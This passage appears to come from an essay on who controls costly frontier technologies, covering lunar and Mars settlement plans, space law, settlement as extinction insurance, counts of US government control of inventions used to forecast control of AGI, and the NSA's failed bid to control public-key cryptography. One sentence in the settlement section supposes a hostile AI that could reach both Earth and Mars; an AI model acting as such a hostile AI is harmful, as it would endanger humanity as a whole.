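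Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026. The American government plans to practise docking with SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers in Earth orbit in 2027, land two astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028, and build a base there in the 2030s. One of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets exploded during a ground test in May 2026 and destroyed the company's Florida launch site, delaying the first flight of its cargo lander.

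China has kept its lunar programme under the state. An official told a conference that China intends to land two astronauts before 2030, using one Long March 10 rocket for the lander and another for the crew (Global Times, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, 2026). Three uncrewed flights will come first, one a year from 2027 to 2029, and the last will rehearse almost the entire mission. People's Daily's *China to accelerate lunar mission plans this year* (2026) expects the programme to boost China's standing in space, which is much the same reason the United States had for Apollo.

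Neither government has funded a self-supporting settlement. NASA's base would be a long-term outpost for its astronauts. SpaceX wants to settle Mars but has no credible date for doing so, since Musk's 2016 plan had crews leaving as early as 2022 and none has left. Bezos wants a trillion people to live across the solar system, many of them in habitats like O'Neill's, but has not said when the first habitat would open.

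### What the first settlement could fix

The first choice of site could have lasting effects. Near the Moon's south pole, a few ridges receive sunlight for most of the year and stand close to dark craters that may contain ice. A base needs sunlight for power and ice for water and fuel. Once the best site has landing pads and power lines, later arrivals will have reason to settle nearby and share them, just as Arthur's buyers chose the product that others already owned.

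Musk and Bezos disagree about whether people should live on planets at all. People on Mars would have about 38% of Earth's gravity, with unknown effects on children growing up there, while the builders of a rotating habitat could set its gravity by choosing how fast it spins. Simberg, who prefers habitats, points out that a company could legally own one and sell homes in it like flats, but nobody knows how far it could own land on Mars.

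The company that transports settlers would decide who could go. SpaceX already accepts private bookings for the Moon and Mars, and the cryptocurrency investor Chun Wang says he will be on its first Mars flight (WTOP News' *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026)). A company can choose passengers by wealth, profession or opinion, whereas NASA chooses its astronauts by training and health. The first few hundred people would set the language, customs and politics that later settlers would encounter.

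A settlement served by one company would depend heavily on it. Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only about every 26 months, so settlers who missed a delivery of spare parts might wait more than two years for the next. The company could raise its prices or refuse to carry a critic home. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that life in space could favour tyranny, because whoever controls the oxygen supply can threaten everyone. A second carrier would reduce this danger, which is one reason NASA's insistence on two landers matters beyond the Moon.

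### Who answers for a private settlement

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise it. If an American company harmed a Chinese base, China would complain to the US government. The treaty's drafters expected few private activities, so they wrote little about how a state should supervise a private settlement. The United States licenses launches and re-entries, but it has no full system for governing what people do in space between the two.

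Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space. The United States and several other countries have passed laws that let companies own what they mine there, though not the ground. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners began signing in 2020, also allow "safety zones" around equipment to prevent interference. A large enough zone could work almost like a claim to land, which would give the first arrival another advantage.

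SpaceX proposed a different arrangement in its 2020 customer terms for Starlink. Customers who used the service on Mars would agree that Mars was a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority or sovereignty. Settlers would resolve disputes through "self-governing principles" agreed at the time of settlement. The clause on sovereignty largely repeats Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but denying governments any authority conflicts with the treaty, because a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its register and the people in them, and a contract with internet customers cannot release the United States from its duty to supervise the company.

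In practice, American officials could enforce the law on Mars only through the company's property and people on Earth. This leverage would be strong at first, because officials could refuse permission for the next supply ship, but it would weaken if the settlement could survive without deliveries. The Starlink clause has no clear legal force today, but settlers can infer from it which side the company would take.

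### Whether settlement would make humanity safer

SpaceX defends settlement as protection against extinction. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," the company wrote in its prospectus (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Musk has described a second inhabited planet as insurance against natural disasters and human-made dangers, including AI.

The value of this insurance depends on whether the two planets face separate dangers. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century if it stays on Earth. If a self-sufficient Mars settlement had its own, unrelated 10% chance, the chance of losing both would be only 1%. But a war or a hostile AI might reach both planets. With a 5% chance of a shared disaster and a further 5% chance of a separate one on each planet, the chance of losing both would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 5.2%. Settlement would then roughly halve the risk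 instead of cutting it by nine-tenths.

Critics add that shelters on Earth could provide much of the same protection for far less money. Even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity. Supporters of settlement usually reply that a shelter would be on the same planet as whatever caused the disaster, and that people who lived in one only for safety might not maintain it for centuries, while settlers in space would have other reasons to maintain their settlement.

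Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, argues that space settlement would make humanity less safe. Michaud quotes an early version of his criticism, which dismissed the "old frontier illusion" of an Eden in space. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he developed it into a case against colonising space for the foreseeable future. He argues in part that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also use one as a weapon by pushing it towards the Earth. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 60 megatons of energy, about 4,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

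The other part is political. Deudney expects distant settlements to seek independence and develop different interests, and their inhabitants to eventually become biologically different from people on Earth. The settlements would have few shared institutions to settle disputes, and each would have reason to fear the others. Agreements to restrain dangerous technology would also become harder to keep because every independent settlement could decide for itself, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Deudney supports using space for science, monitoring the Earth and arms control, none of which needs colonies.

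The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar argument about war in 2018. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied the next year, calling this picture of permanent conflict unpersuasive and warning that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Zubrin argues that people fight largely because they believe resources are limited, and that opening new worlds would weaken that belief. Defenders of settlement can also point out that an asteroid would take months or years to arrive, in plain view, while existing missiles take about half an hour.

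These replies weaken the claim that war would be likely, but they do not rule war out. People have often fought over status or religion, or out of fear, even when they had enough land. In the second example above, a new 5% chance of a war that destroyed both planets would be enough to cancel the whole benefit of settlement. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to say whether it is above or below 5%.

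Both arguments apply mainly to settlements that can survive alone. A base that needs supplies from Earth would die if Earth could no longer send them, so it offers little insurance, and it could not start a war. Self-sufficiency would bring both the protection and the danger, and it would also remove the main hold that governments have over the settlers they are supposed to supervise.

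## What a count of inventions shows about cost and government control

The seven technologies described so far are famous, and famous cases tend to be extreme. A longer list of inventions, compiled without regard to cost, gives a fairer test. In September 2024 Luise, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, used such a list to estimate how often the US government had controlled important innovations. Luise wrote the study, *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, to help forecast who will control artificial general intelligence, but part of it compares costly inventions with cheaper ones.

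### How the study counted

Bill Anderson-Samways, a policy researcher, had compiled the underlying data in 2023 but had not published them. They cover 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, because some cases count as fractions. He chose three kinds of technology that might resemble general AI: general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy; ambitious technologies, which a serious scientific field set out to build and then built; and dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and hostile uses.

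Luise counted the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with a company or another country could qualify, but regulation alone could not. The laser (1960) scores 0 and the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer (1943) scores 0.33 because several parties developed it under different arrangements.

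An innovation counted as costly if the party that completed it spent more than $1 billion, restated as a share of GDP. Luise simplified the conversion by dividing several years' spending by a single year's GDP. Most innovations cost either more than $1 billion or no more than the low hundreds of millions. The exception was ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, at about $675 million.

| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
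|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |

The US government controlled costly innovations about 1.6 times as often as cheaper ones, which is the direction the claim predicts. But it did not control five of the eight costly innovations, and about 60% of all the innovations it controlled were in the cheaper group.

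### How uncertain the cost gap is

With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. If the cases were independent draws from a larger population of inventions, the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ cases, would be

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

The standard error of the gap between the costly and cheaper groups is √[(0.375 × 0.625)/8 + (0.241 × 0.759)/19.5], or about 20 percentage points. The gap itself is 13 points, with a rough 95% interval from −25 to +52. The data are therefore consistent with the government controlling costly inventions much more often than cheaper ones, but also with it controlling them less often. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula is crude for groups this small and the inventions are not a random sample.

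If the real gap were 13 points, a study would need about 180 costly inventions and 180 cheaper ones to have an 80% chance of detecting it. There may not be 180 important inventions that cost so much.

Luise described the results as exploratory guesses. Because AI is expensive to develop, Luise suggested giving each costly case three times the weight of a cheaper one, which raises the overall rate of government control only from 28% to 31%.

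### Why war and cost are hard to separate

The gap between war and peace is about as large as the cost gap, at 15 points with a standard error of 17. Luise counted the two world wars and the Cold War as wartime, leaving out smaller conflicts that threatened the United States less. This essentially compares the period from the First World War to the end of the Cold War with the years before and after it. American science and industry also differed in many other ways between those periods. Luise still considers war the best explanation, because many of the government's projects had an explicit military purpose.

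War could account for much of the apparent effect of cost. Suppose that cost made no difference, and that the government controlled 35% of wartime inventions and 19% of peacetime ones. If all eight costly inventions came from wartime, the government would control 35% of them but only 25% of the cheaper ones, because most of the cheaper ones would come from peacetime. War alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between costly and cheaper inventions, which is most of the observed 13-point gap.

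Cost could produce part of the gap between war and peace in the same way. With the same overlap, cost alone would create a gap of about 7 points. To separate the effects of cost and war, a researcher would need enough costly peacetime inventions to compare with costly wartime ones. Eight costly cases would allow at most four in each group.

### Which stage counts as the invention?

One reader of the forum post objected to some of the scores in the data. The aeroplane has a score of 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government in the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also has a 0, although the American government started, directed and largely paid for the public project.

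Luise replied that nearly all the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who treated the Wright brothers, then unaffiliated with any government, as the relevant inventors of the aeroplane. Luise thought the labels were reasonable on average, even if some were debatable. But with only eight costly cases, a few debatable labels can change the result completely. The table shows the effect of changing one case at a time, assuming the genome was among the costly ones.

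| Change | Costly | Cheaper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 24% | 13 points |
| Genome becomes government-controlled | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| One costly government case becomes private | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
| Aeroplane becomes government-controlled, at the Wrights' cost | 38% | 29% | 8 points |
| Aeroplane becomes government-controlled, at its wartime cost | 44% | 25% | 19 points |

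The two aeroplane rows show that the stage a researcher chooses can change both the cost and the type of control recorded for an invention. In 1903 the aeroplane was cheap and privately controlled, while by 1943 it was expensive and depended on government orders. A researcher who dates some inventions from their first demonstration and others from large-scale production will tend to find more government control among the expensive ones. That pattern may reflect a real effect of scaling up, but it does not show that governments are more likely to be the first to develop an expensive technology.

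Luise acknowledged that the data were inconsistent about stages, but argued that this mattered less for forecasting AI, since nobody knows which stage will be crucial. The reader replied that, by the standard applied to the aeroplane, AI could never count as government-controlled, because private researchers had invented neural networks with little government involvement. The Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's early network, however, which weakens that example. For future work, Luise suggested measuring government control separately at each stage and weighting the stages by their likely importance.

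The reader also found the list arbitrary. "Nanotechnology" is a whole field, while another entry is a single technique for letting a virus infect new hosts. The list includes the standard model of particle physics but not relativity. Luise agreed this was a concern and attributed most of the omissions to lack of time. The list also omits CRISPR.

### Who controlled the rest?

The claim about cost concerns established institutions of every kind, but the count measures only the US government's role. A technology developed by the German state or a giant American company gets the same score as one built in a garage. Anderson-Samways originally included allied governments too, but Luise left them out because the forecast was about the United States.

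This matters most for the five costly innovations that the American government did not control. The 38% would be the same whether large companies and other states controlled all five or outsiders did. In the first case, institutions would have controlled every costly innovation, as the claim predicts. The second case would be strong evidence against the claim.

The cheaper group has the same problem. The US government did not control about three-quarters of its innovations, but those could belong to outsiders, universities or large firms. The study therefore cannot show whether low cost helps outsiders, which is half of the claim.

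### A second count, with larger projects

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, later compiled a list of 35 innovations developed in the United States. They used a stricter definition of a government-led project than Luise had, requiring that the government both decide whether and when development started or stopped and acquire the finished product.

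They sorted the innovations into five overlapping classes. The government led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of notable past developments in AI. A megaproject cost more than 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion today, which is far above Luise's threshold.

The 78% figure for megaprojects is the strongest support in either count for the claim about cost. However, seven projects out of nine would give that figure, and if the sample was that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 94%. There is also no comparison group of cheaper projects of the same kind. Megaprojects may differ from AI programs in their military value or lack of customers as well as their cost.

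The shares are higher than Luise's partly because the second count leaves out inventions developed abroad or by several countries together. The car, for example, was a German invention, so it counted against American government control in the first dataset but is not in the second. The genome project is also absent. A simple regression that weights all five classes equally predicts a 59% chance that the government would lead a project with all five features, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

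The two counts also differ on government control. Luise, who classed people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, estimated that contractors completed only 22% of the innovations the government controlled. In the second count, private contracts and government-coordinated groups of laboratories were the most common arrangements, and the government never took over a private project partway through. A state can therefore direct an expensive project while companies or universities do much of the work.

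Anderson-Samways and Delaney showed their data to six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked how likely the government was to lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming this happens in the United States by 2035. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates because of the historical data, and three of them mentioned megaprojects. But most changed their estimates only slightly, and the final average was 34%, well below the regression's 59%.

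Some participants thought high cost made government control less likely. Congress might be unwilling to match what AI companies already spend, although a national security crisis could change that.

### Leung's model of changing interests

Both counts give each invention one score, although who controls an invention often changes over decades. Leung models those changes in her thesis on strategic general-purpose technologies, which have both great economic value and military importance. In her model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from harm. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research.

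At first nobody knows whether the technology will make money, so the state pays for most of the research, and universities and government laboratories carry it out. Once profitable uses appear, private investors fund the technology, production gets cheaper and many companies enter the market. Later a few large firms dominate. By then an accident or misuse has often alarmed the public, and the state restricts what firms and researchers can sell or publish, especially abroad.

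In this model, the state loses its lead because private profits become more certain, even if the total cost is still rising. The state then relies more on its power to make laws, which it can use without outspending companies. The model fits AI, where the American military was the main early backer and private firms later took over. Leung predicted in 2019 that the state would try to regain influence over AI through tools such as export controls, and the United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in 2022.

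The model fits some other technologies less well. Leung starts her history of aerospace in 1957, when the state was already funding the field. If she had started earlier, private individuals would have come first, since the Wrights paid for their own aeroplane and the Guggenheims paid for most of Goddard's early rocket work. She also developed the model from existing research and intuition and refined it using her three case studies (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography), so its fit with those cases is not an independent test.

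Luise looked for the long-term shift towards private companies that Leung describes by plotting the share of government-controlled inventions over time. The share peaked around 1945 but showed no clear long-term decline. However, each point combined only three inventions, too few to reveal anything but a very large change.

### How the NSA lost control of public-key cryptography

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is Leung's clearest example of a cheap strategic technology that a state tried to keep for itself. Until the 1970s, the government conducted nearly all American research on it in secret. The main employer of cryptographers was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

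In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Previously, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In the new system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon produced a practical version, known as RSA. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real systems use numbers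 hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers cannot split in any useful time.

Developing public-key cryptography took mathematics and an ordinary computer. Diffie was an outsider in that he never held a formal academic position, but his co-author and the RSA inventors worked at leading universities. British intelligence had discovered similar methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but that did not stop others from having the same idea.

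The NSA first tried to control cryptography research through its funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 1977 it told an NSF official that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over such research. He challenged this, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. The NSF agreed but warned that reviews would miss the most troublesome discoveries, which tended to come unexpectedly from theoretical computer science. Because another agency funded the cryptography researchers, the NSA had less power over them than the National Institutes of Health had over genetic engineers.

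Legal threats did not work either. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference at Cornell University that presenting papers on encryption might break the law, but several universities backed their researchers and the conference went ahead. The next year the NSA used secrecy orders under a 1951 law to try to block patent applications by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher. It withdrew both orders after public criticism.

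Many academics agreed in the early 1980s to send the agency their papers voluntarily, and it reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. When the agency asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, the company complied, but one of the paper's reviewers leaked it online. One person's refusal was enough to prevent secrecy, as Joliot's had been with fission in 1939. The 1940 review of fission papers had worked better, probably because physicists who feared a German bomb were more willing to cooperate.

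The NSA had more success with technical standards. IBM submitted an encryption method that became the federal standard in 1977, after the NSA insisted on cutting its key length by more than half. The shorter key made the code easier to break by trying every possible key. In 1998 a civil liberties group broke it this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

In 1993 President Clinton approved the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. It used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key so that officials can decode messages when the law allows. By then people could download Pretty Good Privacy, a strong public-key encryption program, from the internet. A software trade association counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside. The association's members wanted looser export rules, but its count still showed that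 American restrictions could not keep the technology from foreigners.

Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. In 2000 it relaxed most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption. Vermeer notes that things without a physical form are far harder to govern than physical ones. The government could guard uranium and the plants that enriched it, but anyone could copy an encryption program at almost no cost.
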